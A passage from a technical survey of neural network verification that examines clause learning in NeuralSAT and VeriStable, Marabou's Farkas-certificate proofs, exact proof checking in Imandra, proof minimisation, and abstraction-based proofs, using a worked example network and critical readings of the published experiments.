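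The illustration takes four short clauses for granted. In a real run they have to come from the theory solver, and the published routine gives no reasons. Deduction returns only "true" or "false". It doesn't name the phases that caused a conflict, and it adds the phases from step 7 without recording what implied them. Without such reasons, the obvious valid clause is the one that forbids all the decisions on the current path together. The worked run in the 2023 paper fits this reading. It attributes its first conflict to x4 because no other neuron has a phase yet. (The program itself may do more than its published pseudocode.)

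The bounds contain the information needed for shorter explanations. In the running example, the coefficients of the linear bound showed that an active x4 was enough to close a state in which x3's phase was also fixed. In a deep network, bounds can depend on more phases. Step 4 narrows the input box using all the fixed phases at once, so any later bound may depend on any of them. Step 5 then draws the lines for each undecided neuron from its current range, which depends on the box and on phases in earlier layers.

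A verifier could shorten the clause by recording which phases each range depends on, much as PICID traces the multipliers of its linear programs. It could also drop one decision at a time and recompute the bounds to check whether the state still closes. Duong and colleagues do not describe either method.

### What a clause with every decision can prune

Suppose a state closes after the decisions a, b and c, and the search learns a clause that forbids all three together. Every other branch of the same search tree leaves this path at one of the three splits, so it contains the opposite of a, b or c. The clause is therefore already true on that branch and forces no further assignments.

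On the current path, once a and b hold, the clause forces the opposite of c, which is the branch ordinary branch and bound would visit next anyway. If that branch is also ruled out, the two clauses combine into "not both a and b", which again only does what ordinary backtracking would do.

Such a clause can save work after a restart, when the search splits on neurons in a different order. If a and b both hold on a new path, the clause implies the opposite of c without a call to the theory solver. A clause with 16 phases does this only if 15 of them recur on the new path. That may happen when the search splits on the same influential neurons again, but it becomes less likely as clauses grow.

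Duong and colleagues report an average clause size of 16 for their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons. They point out that such a clause can block 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments and conclude that clause learning becomes more powerful as networks grow. But that number is so large mainly because the network is large. A clause with 16 phases excludes one in 65,536 phase combinations in a network of any size, and a verifier without clauses discards the same combinations when its bounds rule out that state. The paper doesn't give the average number of decisions before a conflict, which would be more useful because a number well above 16 would mean that the analysis had shortened the clauses.

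### The 2023 experiments

To test clause learning and restarts, Duong and colleagues built a benchmark of hard queries. They varied the architecture of one image classifier to obtain 42 networks with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. They then removed the queries that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 20 seconds. The remaining 60 queries were all UNSAT, and each run had 30 minutes per query.

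The full version of NeuralSAT solved 58 of them. A version without restarts solved 38, so restarts raised the number by 53 per cent. Both versions used clause learning, so this increase measures the effect of adding restarts to clause learning. The experiment did not include a version without clause learning.

NeuralSAT restarted at most three times, after 300 branches or 50 seconds, and used a new order of splits each time. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would amount to rerunning the verifier with another random seed and would help little, but they didn't test this. They found that restarts lowered the median number of iterations by 11 per cent and the median number of decisions by 9 per cent. They attribute this to learned clauses, but replacing a bad order of splits could have the same effect.

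The results of other tools on these queries are also a reason for caution. MN-BaB solved 47 and α,β-CROWN solved all 60, both without this kind of clause learning. NeuralSAT with clauses but no restarts solved fewer than either.

Duong and colleagues also compared NeuralSAT with the versions of Marabou from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. The table counts SAT and UNSAT answers together.

| Networks | Queries with a known answer | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2021 | Marabou 2022 |
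|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 184 | 184 | 142 |
| Digit classifiers | 79 | 57 | 55 | 47 |
| Large image classifiers | 192 | 187 | no results | no results |
| Residual networks | 72 | 61 | no results | no results |
| The hard benchmark | 60 | 58 | no results | no results |

NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou on large networks can't show that clause learning helps, although NeuralSAT's developers regard it as evidence because Marabou lacked clause learning. Marabou reported errors on the large image classifiers, so the two tools' searches were never compared there, and the tools also differ in their bounds and GPU use. Both tools worked on ACAS Xu, but NeuralSAT uses a shortcut for small problems that splits the input region, so that result is little evidence about learning clauses over activation phases. Both Marabou versions in the comparison are also older than Marabou 2.0.

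### VeriStable reduces the number of splits

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented the next extension of NeuralSAT, VeriStable, which does more work in the theory solver. VeriStable adds a search for stable neurons, parallel exploration and restarts.

A neuron that looks undecided under LiRPA's bounds may turn out to be stable under tighter ones. VeriStable computes these with a mixed-integer program, in which each undecided neuron has a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

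- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z
- x ≤ a·u
- x ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, these inequalities force x to 0, and with a = 1 they force it to equal z. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle. Solving such programs for every neuron would take too long, so VeriStable selects up to 64 neurons at a time, choosing those with a bound closest to zero. It first tightens whichever bound is closer to zero, and tries the other only if the neuron is still undecided. In the 2024 paper's worked example, LiRPA bounds a neuron's weighted sum between −0.16 and 0.9. The solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is active and the search doesn't have to split on it.

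The parallel search takes up to 4,000 states from a queue and processes them together. Both halves of each split go into the queue, so VeriStable doesn't need to backtrack. It restarts when it has processed too many states or when too many are waiting.

Duong and colleagues tested these additions on 51 UNSAT queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 15 minutes per query.

| Additions to NeuralSAT | Queries solved | Average time, including timeouts |
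|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 867 s |
| stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| all three | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilisation and parallel search help each other. Each phase the solver fixes removes half of the cases below that state, so the 4,000 parallel slots cover a larger share of the tree. Stabilisation can take a considerable part of the running time, but it fixes most neurons early in the search, when fixing each one saves the most work. Restarts let NeuralSAT solve three more queries without stabilisation and ten more with it.

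As in 2023, the experiment includes no version without clause learning. Duong and colleagues suggest that parallel search also helps parts of the tree share learned clauses faster. Sharing a clause can help only when it omits some of the decisions on its path, because the states waiting in the queue already satisfy any clause that lists all of those decisions.

The benchmark contains 51 queries, all of which α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB had failed to solve within 200 seconds. With the longer limit, α,β-CROWN solved 40 of them and MN-BaB solved 20. VeriStable's lead over them is therefore weak evidence of how the verifiers compare on ordinary queries, although the selection doesn't affect the comparison between VeriStable's own versions in the same way.

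### The current system

*NeuralSAT*, the 2025 tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a system with the parallel search, restarts and stabilisation. It also handles more kinds of layers and activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh. Adding a new layer or activation function mainly requires a way to bound it inside the theory solver.

That version added two optimisations. NeuralSAT often timed out on networks with many outputs because of their memory use, so it now checks several output constraints at once and uses looser bounds that need much less memory. For small fully connected ReLU networks, it first tries to solve the whole query as a mixed-integer program and starts the DPLL(T) search only if this fails.

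On twelve benchmarks from the 2024 competition, the new version solved 2,277 queries and its predecessor 2,174. Almost all of the 103 additional answers come from three benchmarks. Duong and colleagues credit the change in memory use for 61 answers on two benchmarks of image classifiers with many outputs, and the mixed-integer program for 41 on a benchmark of language networks. Neither optimisation relies on the SMT search, and the mixed-integer program can bypass it completely.

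The project page still describes NeuralSAT as a DPLL(T) verifier, and the tool keeps clauses, constraint propagation and restarts, but only restarts have a measured benefit. The 2023 experiment switched off restarts alone, the 2024 experiment kept clause learning on throughout, and the 2025 paper compares complete versions of the tool. Clause learning may well contribute, especially after restarts, but none of these experiments measures its effect separately. The largest measured gains come from running many states in parallel and from fixing phases inside the theory solver.

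Running NeuralSAT with clause learning switched off would show how much the learning helps, though shorter explanations might change the result. Duong and colleagues are also exploring a rule that splits first on neurons from learned clauses, as some SAT solvers do with variables. Shorter explanations would also help this rule, since a clause that lists every decision includes irrelevant ones.

### Bounds that keep linear constraints

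NeuralSAT's fourth step loses information because it reduces the whole linear program to one range per input. In the running example, x3 is active when x2 ≥ x1 − 2. This condition narrows neither input's range, so it doesn't tighten the bounds in step 5 unless the propagation itself includes it.

Bound-propagation verifiers face the same problem. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, addresses it in a component of α,β-CROWN. Its methods use linear constraints to remove parts of the input region that the verifier has already covered or that lie outside the current subproblem, and to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons.

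In the running example, the first idea proves the query UNSAT without a split, although the original bound of x5 ≤ 1/6 was too loose to do so. DeepPoly/CROWN starts with x5 ≤ (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − 1. A counterexample needs x5 ≥ 0.05, so the right-hand side must also be at least 0.05. Within the input box, this requires x1 ≥ 0.86 and x2 ≤ −1.3. On the remaining box, z4 is at most −1.3, so x4 is inactive and x5 is at most −1. NeuralSAT's linear program can't narrow the box at this point because it omits both undecided neurons.

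Another option is to change the abstract domain, the family of sets (such as boxes) that a verifier uses to describe possible values. A constrained domain attaches further conditions to each set, so in principle it could keep x2 ≥ x1 − 2 along with the box instead of losing it in step 4. However, each bound may then depend on more of the fixed phases, which could make explanations longer unless the verifier records which conditions it used.

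## How can a hybrid prove that no counterexample exists?

The counterexample is the evidence for a SAT answer, but an UNSAT answer has no evidence unless the verifier records why each part of its search failed. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made Marabou produce proofs for its UNSAT answers in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. At the time, they knew of no other neural network verifier that produced proofs.

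### Farkas' lemma

Their proofs rest on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Marabou uses it for a list of equations A·v = 0 in which every variable has a lower and an upper limit, l ≤ v ≤ u. Exactly one of two things is then true:

- Some v satisfies all the equations and all the limits.
- There is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, for which the left side of the combined equation w·A·v = 0 is negative for every v within the limits.

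The list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. To check it, a program multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives an equation of the form c1·v1 + … + cn·vn = 0. The program then finds the largest possible value of the left side by setting variables with positive coefficients to their upper limits and those with negative coefficients to their lower limits. If this value is below zero, the constraints have no solution, because any solution would make the left side equal zero.

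In the running example, the query is whether x5 can reach 0.05 when x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between −2 and 2. To write it in Marabou's form, let k be a variable whose limits are both 1, to stand for the constants. As before, d3 = x3 − z3 and d4 = x4 − z4 are the differences between output and pre-activation. Let t be the distance from x4 up to the sloping upper line of its triangle. The variables d3, d4 and t are all at least zero.

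| | Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + k − z3 = 0 | −2/3 |
| E2 | x1 + x2 − k − z4 = 0 | 1/3 |
| E3 | −x3 + x4 − k − x5 = 0 | 1 |
| E4 | x3 − z3 − d3 = 0 | 2/3 |
| E5 | x4 − z4 − d4 = 0 | 0 |
| E6 | (1/3)·z4 + (4/3)·k − x4 − t = 0 | 1 |

In the sum, the terms in x2, x4, z3 and z4 cancel:

(2/3)·x1 − (2/3)·k − (1/3)·x3 − (2/3)·d3 − t − x5 = 0.

Since x3, d3 and t are never negative, x5 ≤ (2/3)·x1 − 2/3 ≤ 0, which is the LP's bound. This contradicts x5 ≥ 0.05. In the lemma, the left side is at most −0.05, so the six multipliers prove the query UNSAT.

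The weights of the inequalities (two thirds for x3 ≥ z3, one third for x3 ≥ 0 and one for the upper line of x4) appear as the coefficients of d3, x3 and t. The certificate doesn't have to list them separately, because they follow from the multipliers of the equations.

Small rounding errors in the multipliers often leave a certificate valid. With 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 2/3 and 1/3, the terms in x2 and z4 no longer cancel completely, but the left side still cannot exceed −0.035. Larger errors can make a valid certificate fail the check, but they cannot make a false one pass as long as the checker's arithmetic is correct.

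### A Farkas vector for every bound

Simplex can supply these multipliers because it only adds multiples of equations to one another. To recover the multipliers, Isac and colleagues give each original equation a variable that occurs nowhere else. After any number of pivots, the coefficient of that variable in a tableau row shows what multiple of the original equation the row contains.

Bound tightening makes such a proof harder to produce, because a conflict may depend on a long chain of derived bounds. Marabou can derive thousands of bounds in one simplex run, and many play no part in the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list, called a Farkas vector, can be used to derive its bound directly from the ground bounds,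 which are the limits set by the query or by case splits. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, it overwrites the old vector. For n variables and m equations, the vectors contain 2·n·m numbers, however many bounds Marabou derives.

All vectors start at zero. Suppose Marabou tightens a bound on v using an equation v = c1·v1 + c2·v2 + …, which may itself be a combination of the original equations. The new vector is the sum of two parts:

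1. the multipliers that produce this equation from the original ones;
2. for each vj on the right, cj times the vector of the bound on vj that the calculation used.

The six steps that settled the running example by constraint-level tightening show how this works. They use only E1 to E5, and Marabou's encoding has no equation like E6. The first step rearranges E3 to x4 = x3 + x5 + k, which gives x4 ≥ 0 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The vector for this step is (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), because the rearranged equation is E3 with all signs reversed.

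### Lemmas for steps through a ReLU

Marabou can derive from x4 ≥ 1.05 that the neuron is active and that z4 ≥ 1.05. No Farkas vector can justify this step, because the equations and limits also allow x4 = 1.05 with a negative z4 and a large d4, a combination that only the ReLU constraint excludes.

The proof therefore records the step as a lemma consisting of the new bound, the rule that produced it, and a Farkas vector for the bound the rule was applied to. Here the vector is (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), and the rule is that a positive lower bound on a ReLU's output also holds for its pre-activation. After this, z4 ≥ 1.05 counts as a ground bound, and its Farkas vector is zero.

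The 2022 proof format allows five such rules, which transfer bounds between z and x just as the ReLU rules of constraint-level tightening do. Another of the five derives x4 ≤ 2 from z4 ≤ 2, which follows from E2. With these two lemmas, the remaining steps use only equations.

| Derived bound | Equation used | Farkas vector for E1 to E5 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 ≤ 0.95 | E3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| x2 ≥ 1.05 | E2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0) |
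| z3 ≥ 1.025 | E1 | (1, −1/2, 0, 0, 0) |
| x3 ≥ 1.025 | E4 | (1, −1/2, 0, −1, 0) |

The third row adds half of the vector for x2 to E1 because z3 contains 0.5·x2. The last row contains the whole derivation of x3 ≥ 1.025, so Marabou no longer needs the intermediate bounds on x2 and z3.

The two bounds on x3 contradict each other. Subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives the certificate (−1, 1/2, 1, 1, 0), which combines the equations into

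x1 + x4 − 0.5·z4 − d3 − x5 − 2.5·k = 0.

The left side is at most 1 + 2 − 0.525 − 0 − 0.05 − 2.5 = −0.075. The complete proof consists of two lemmas and this vector. Isac and colleagues show that every conflict simplex finds amounts to one variable having a lower bound above its upper bound, so the method works for all such conflicts.

### Proof trees

If Marabou finds no contradiction at the start, it splits on a neuron, and the proof branches into a tree. The root is the query, each inner node records a case split, and each leaf has a Farkas certificate for one closed search state. A lemma belongs to the node where Marabou derived it and holds in all the nodes below.

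Suppose Marabou had split on x4 in the running example without using any lemmas. The tree would have two leaves:

| Leaf | New limit | Certificate | Combined equation | Largest left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x4 active | d4 ≤ 0 | (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3·k − d3 + d4 − x5 = 0 | −0.55 |
| x4 inactive | x4 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −x3 + x4 − k − x5 = 0 | −1.05 |

A checker goes through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of one neuron, so no case is missing. It adds each branch's new limits as it descends and tests the certificate in every leaf.

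Bounds found before a split, and their vectors, carry over to both branches. A split can only narrow the ground bounds, so an old vector still gives a valid bound and sometimes a tighter one. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) proved x3 ≤ 0.95 when x4 could be as large as 2. In the branch with x4 ≤ 0, the same vector proves x3 ≤ −1.05. That contradicts x3 ≥ 0, so the vector is also the certificate for the leaf.

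In the 2022 version, a split to the active phase added the equation x = z, which lengthened the vectors further down the tree. The encoding in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* adds no equations at a split, so every vector in a tree has the same length. The number of leaves still depends on the search, and a query that needs a million closed states needs a million certificates.

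### Certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested their proofs on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The proofs for these 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query.

Marabou's own checker accepted all but 77 of the leaves, or more than 99.99 per cent. Those 77 came from 16 of the 113 queries, usually only a few from each. One query had many more, perhaps because its equations contain very small coefficients.

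For each rejected leaf, Isac and colleagues passed the corresponding subproblem to cvc5, a general SMT solver that computes more precisely than Marabou. It found all 77 subproblems UNSAT, in less than 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty certificates. For these leaves, however, the result depends on the correctness of cvc5, which is itself a complex solver. A solver that produces proofs could remove this dependence, since its proof could replace the faulty certificate in the tree.

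General SMT solvers had done badly on whole ACAS Xu queries, but the leaves are much easier because most of the case splitting is already done. Isac and colleagues suggest exploiting this by having a fast verifier handle most of each query and a precise solver handle the few numerically difficult parts.

Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to Marabou's running time on average. Checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the query. The paper gives the average difference as "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took either one third or two thirds of the solving time.

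The 5.7 per cent figure covers only the extra bookkeeping. For the experiments, Isac and colleagues switched off every tightening method that could not yet produce proofs, except preprocessing, so the figure doesn't show how much slower Marabou becomes without those methods.

### Which tightening steps the proofs cover

The 2022 proofs cover case splits, bounds from single tableau rows and the five ReLU rules. They do not cover preprocessing, which runs before Marabou starts to record the proof. If preprocessing derives a wrong bound, that bound enters the root of the tree as if it were part of the query, and certificates further down the tree may rely on it. On the running example, preprocessing can settle the query without any search, which would leave nothing to record. In principle, the proofs could be extended to cover much of preprocessing, because repeated bound propagation uses the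 same kinds of steps they already cover. Merging equal variables and removing constants would need additional rules.

In its normal mode, Marabou 2.0 runs DeepPoly/CROWN in every search state. Wu and colleagues state that its proof mode supports only some of Marabou's features, and that parallel solving is not one of them. In *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (2025), an early version of the PICID paper, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues disabled symbolic bound tightening because it would need its own way of constructing proofs. They also list abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly, as future work. They don't name DeepPoly among the disabled features, but it was almost certainly disabled too.

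| Step | Status in Marabou's proof mode |
|---|---|
| Case splits | covered by the tree |
| Bounds from tableau rows | covered by Farkas vectors |
| Bounds through a ReLU | covered by lemmas |
| Preprocessing | on, but not covered in 2022 |
| Symbolic bound tightening | off in 2025 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | almost certainly off in 2025 |
| Parallel solving | off in 2025 |

In effect, a user who wants proofs gets constraint-level tightening and simplex but gives up the network-level tightening that Marabou acquired after Reluplex. The proofs are less restricted in the neurons they handle. Experiments in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* include a network with max-pooling and leaky ReLU units. Sigmoid and tanh were still future work in 2022 because they are not piecewise linear.

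### Could the proofs include DeepPoly bounds?

Nothing in Farkas' lemma excludes them, because a DeepPoly bound is itself a combination of linear constraints. In the running example, DeepPoly/CROWN gives x5 ≤ (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − 1. Each step of back-substitution adds a multiple of one equation from the first table:

1. It starts from E3, the equation for the output.
2. To replace x3 by its lower line z3, it adds E4.
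3. To replace x4 by its upper line, it adds E6.
4. To expand z3 and z4 into the inputs, it adds −1 times E1 and 1/3 times E2.

The result is (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − k − d3 − t − x5 = 0, which proves x5 ≤ 1/6. The multipliers −1 and 1/3 are the coefficients of z3 and z4 just before the last step. Back-substitution already computes these coefficients, so a verifier would only have to store them.

E6, the sloping line, does not follow from the other equations, and none of the five ReLU rules produces it. A checker would need a sixth rule that accepts the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) once the proof has established l ≤ z ≤ u with l negative and u positive. For z4, the limits −4 and 2 each follow from E2 alone. In a deeper layer, the limits depend on the sloping lines of earlier layers, and each of those lines needs certified limits too.

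The number of these limits determines how much storage is needed. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and its encoding contains 305 equations for weighted sums and outputs, 300 for the differences d, and up to 300 more for the sloping lines. Vectors for both limits of all 300 pre-activations would contain about 540,000 numbers per search state. With 13,000 leaves, as in the average 2022 proof, that comes to roughly 7 billion numbers, or 56 GB at eight bytes each.

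This is a worst-case estimate. Many entries would be zero, stable neurons need no sloping line, and a verifier could delete every limit that doesn't contribute to a contradiction. Tighter bounds should also reduce the number of leaves.

A verifier could also store just one slope per undecided neuron and have the checker repeat the back-substitution. This would make the proof much smaller, but the checker would have to run a full DeepPoly pass, roughly 4.5 million operations for an ACAS Xu network, in each state that uses DeepPoly. Each operation would also be slower than in the verifier because the checker would use exact arithmetic.

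### Clauses from certificates

PICID, the clause-learning tool built on Marabou, uses these certificates to find the decisions that caused each conflict. In the proof tree for the running example, the leaf where x4 is active yields the clause "x4 is inactive", and the other leaf yields "x4 is active". These clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT.

In the 2025 paper, Isac and colleagues used 2,340 queries about robot navigation to compare this method with other ways of obtaining clauses. The baseline was Marabou without the features incompatible with proofs. Every version solved all the queries.

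| Source of the clauses | Average time, SAT | Average time, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| no clause learning | 0.054 s | 8.29 s |
| all decisions on the current path | 0.094 s | 3.18 s |
| a minimal conflict reported by Gurobi | 0.091 s | 3.09 s |
| Farkas certificates | 0.066 s | 2.34 s |

Over all queries, the version with certificates was about three times as fast as the baseline. Most of the gain on UNSAT queries already appears in the second row, even though a clause that lists every decision can prune very little. All three versions with clauses also used restarts and a new rule for choosing splits, which may account for much of the difference. Comparing the second and fourth rows is a better test of short clauses, since both versions use the new search. Deriving the clauses from certificates cut the average UNSAT time by a further 26 per cent.

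On 180 ACAS Xu queries, each with a 30-hour limit, the baseline solved 175 and every version with clause learning solved all 180. The averages below cover the queries that all versions solved.

| Version | Average time |
|---|---|
| no clause learning | 6,551 s |
| clauses from certificates | 2,550 s |
| the same, with clauses shortened further | 2,769 s |
| clauses and VSIDS | 2,524 s |
| clauses and restarts | 2,308 s |
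| clauses, VSIDS and restarts | 2,204 s |

VSIDS is a standard rule in SAT solvers that prefers variables from recently learned clauses. It made little difference by itself, and restarts helped more. With both, the tool was again about three times as fast as the baseline. Shortening the clauses further took more time than it saved.

These speed-ups are relative to a weakened Marabou, so Isac and colleagues also compared their clause-learning tool with the full version and with NeuralSAT. They used queries about activation patterns, which require certain hidden neurons to be active or inactive. On 235 simple queries, their tool did worse than the other two. It did better on harder combinations of patterns, where NeuralSAT's fast answers came from its initial attacks. With those attacks switched off, NeuralSAT ran out of time or memory on every query in the first three of the four groups.

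The fourth group consisted of 1,020 queries with narrower input ranges, all of them UNSAT. Full Marabou, which ran without learned clauses or proofs, was the fastest tool on these queries. Isac and colleagues suspect that it was faster because it used symbolic bound tightening, which works better when input ranges are narrow and which their own tool had to run without.

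## Who checks the proofs, and what do they cost?

Without a proof, an UNSAT answer is only as reliable as the program that computed it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each have about 20,000 lines of code and intricate optimisations that may hide bugs. Both verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, and α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit numbers, which have only about seven significant digits.

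The annual competition catches some of the resulting errors. Its organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query in advance, so they compare the tools' answers. A false UNSAT answer is caught if another tool returns an input that breaks the property. Otherwise, it earns full points.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. This category includes both wrong UNSAT answers and SAT answers given without a usable counterexample, so the 94 results are not necessarily all false proofs. One fault can also produce many incorrect results, because each benchmark consists of related queries. A proof checker would help only with the wrong UNSAT answers.

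### A checker with exact arithmetic

Proofs reduce the amount of code a user has to trust. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verifying a whole verifier is usually intractable, but verifying a small checker may be feasible. The checker for Marabou's proofs never has to divide, which limits rounding error. If a numerical error has led Marabou to a wrong UNSAT answer, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning.

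However, Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Suppose the largest value of a certificate's left side is 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ − 0.5. The exact result is 0.5, so the certificate proves nothing. But adding the numbers from left to right in 64-bit floating point loses the 1 and gives −0.5, which looks like a contradiction.

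*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a second checker, written in Imandra. Imandra is both a functional programming language and a theorem prover, so the same system can run the checker and prove theorems about its code. The new checker uses exact arithmetic and can take Marabou's rounded multipliers as they are, because every floating-point number is an exact fraction.

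The formal proofs cover the main parts of the algorithm. One shows that constraints with a valid certificate have no solution, which is the direction of Farkas' lemma that the checker needs. Others show that the two branches of a split cover every case and that the lemma steps are sound. In the 2024 version, Desmartin and colleagues had not yet combined these results into one theorem about the whole checker. They also used a pen-and-paper argument to get from Marabou's vector to the witness in the formal version of Farkas' lemma. They needed this step because the vector lists multipliers only for the equations and leaves those for the variables' bounds implicit.

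The project reported a full proof of certificate correctness in 2025. It is less clear whether that proof covers bound-tightening lemmas, because in November 2025 *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* still listed support for them as a planned extension of the 2025 checker. Marabou's usual proofs rely on these lemmas, so a checker that doesn't support them can't fully check those proofs.

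Exact checking is much slower. In a comparison on 90 queries, the exact Imandra checker took about 106 seconds and Marabou's native checker took 0.05 seconds, a roughly 2,000-fold difference. Since both read the same kind of proof, a user could run the fast checker during development and the exact one only for results that matter. A user of the exact checker still has to trust Imandra, the code that reads the proof, and the query at the root of the tree.

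### Removing unused lemmas

Smaller proofs help both checkers. Marabou records a lemma as soon as it derives a bound through a ReLU, before it can know whether any contradiction will need that bound. *Proof Minimization* describes how to delete the superfluous ones. Its basic algorithm, dependency analysis, runs whenever the search closes a leaf:

1. Multiply out the leaf's certificate to get the combined equation.
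2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, look up where its upper limit came from. For each one with a negative coefficient, look up its lower limit.
3. Keep every lemma that supplied one of these limits.
4. Repeat the analysis on the vector of each of those lemmas, using only limits that are older than the lemma.

In the running example, the certificate gave the equation x1 + x4 − 0.5·z4 − d3 − x5 − 2.5·k = 0, which uses the lemmas x4 ≤ 2 and z4 ≥ 1.05. If Marabou had also recorded the lemma x3 ≤ 2.5, the analysis would show that neither this equation nor the vectors that justify the other two lemmas use it. Marabou can delete an unused lemma like this to free memory once the search has finished with the part of the tree where the lemma holds.

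A second algorithm removes lemmas that a certificate uses but doesn't need. It computes how much the left side would rise if each lemma's limit went back to its original value. It then drops lemmas, starting with the smallest rise, as long as the left side stays negative. In the example, the left side is at most −0.075. Replacing z4 ≥ 1.05 with the original limit z4 ≥ −4 would raise it by 2.525, so the lemma has to stay. If the query were whether x5 can reach 3, the left side of the same equation would be at most −3.025 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could go.

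This greedy order leaves each vector with the fewest possible lemmas, but the whole proof may still have more than the minimum, because several vectors can share a lemma. A third algorithm therefore starts by trying to remove the lemmas that depend on many others.

The experiments used six benchmarks and the native checker. The table gives averages for the second algorithm, over the queries that every version solved. Proof size is the number of vectors for lemmas and leaves.

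| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
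| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Dependency analysis alone accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu it removed 80.4 per cent of the vectors, and the second algorithm raised this only to 82.5 per cent. For the digit classifier, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, checking the proofs before minimisation took longer than the average verification time of 1,278 seconds.

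Memory was the more serious problem on ACAS Xu. With 16 GB, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries when it kept every lemma. With dependency analysis, it never ran out and proved 107 queries UNSAT instead of 82. The more thorough algorithms proved 104 and 96 queries UNSAT and ran out of memory on 11 and 20, respectively. On the digit and text classifiers, however, the second algorithm solved the most UNSAT queries.

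Minimisation never removes a leaf, and the exact checker would still be slow after it. If the exact checker's ratio of 2,000 held for the ACAS Xu proofs, minimisation would shorten an average check from more than a day and a half to between four and five hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a different experiment.

### Proving the property on a smaller network

Another way to shorten proofs is to shrink the network first. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, combine Marabou with CORA, a verification toolbox that can merge neurons with similar ranges. CORA removes the merged neurons and adds an interval to the next layer that covers every contribution they could have made. The resulting abstract network outputs a range of values for each input. If this range always includes the original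 network's output, a property that holds for the abstract network also holds for the original.

In the running example, x3 lies between 0 and 2.5 and enters the output with weight −1. An abstract network without x3 computes x5 = x4 − 1 + p, where p can be any number between −2.5 and 0. This network's output can't exceed 1, which proves x5 < 1.2. The network is too coarse to prove x5 < 0.05 because its output can reach 1 at x1 = 1, x2 = 2, although the real output there is −0.5.

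The method that Elboher and colleagues propose handles both outcomes in a loop:

1. Build an abstract network and run any verifier on it, without proofs.
2. If the answer is SAT, run the input through the original network. Stop if it is a real counterexample. Otherwise, restore some of the removed neurons and go back to step 1.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, produce one proof that the property holds for the abstract network and another that the abstract network covers the original.
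4. If either proof fails, restore some neurons and try again.

Marabou can supply the proof about the abstract network, because p is just an extra bounded input. Alternatively, two inequalities can replace the output equation. The proof that the abstraction is valid works layer by layer. A checker compares the remaining weights with the original ones and recomputes the intervals for the removed neurons. It doesn't have to work out which neurons to merge, and it could use exact arithmetic.

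The first run in each round can use a fast verifier that produces no proofs, so no time is spent recording proofs for abstractions that fail. But a proof-producing verifier then has to solve the last query again. The added intervals also loosen the bounds, which may force more splits and offset the gain from having fewer neurons. Elboher and colleagues expected smaller proofs but had not yet implemented or tested the method.

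Their method doesn't provide proofs for DeepPoly bounds. They mention separate work that addresses this with a programming language for defining verifiers and certifying that the verifiers' linear bounds are sound. Such a certificate applies to the method in general, whereas each of Marabou's proofs applies to a single answer.

### Proofs that list only the phases

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer chose a format that almost any branch-and-bound verifier can write. An activation pattern tree proof (APTP) lists phase combinations, one for each search state that the verifier closed. If a verifier splits on x4 in the running example and closes both halves, its proof has two entries, "x4 is active" and "x4 is inactive". The file contains no multipliers, neuron bounds or network weights, and the checker reads the weights from the original network file.

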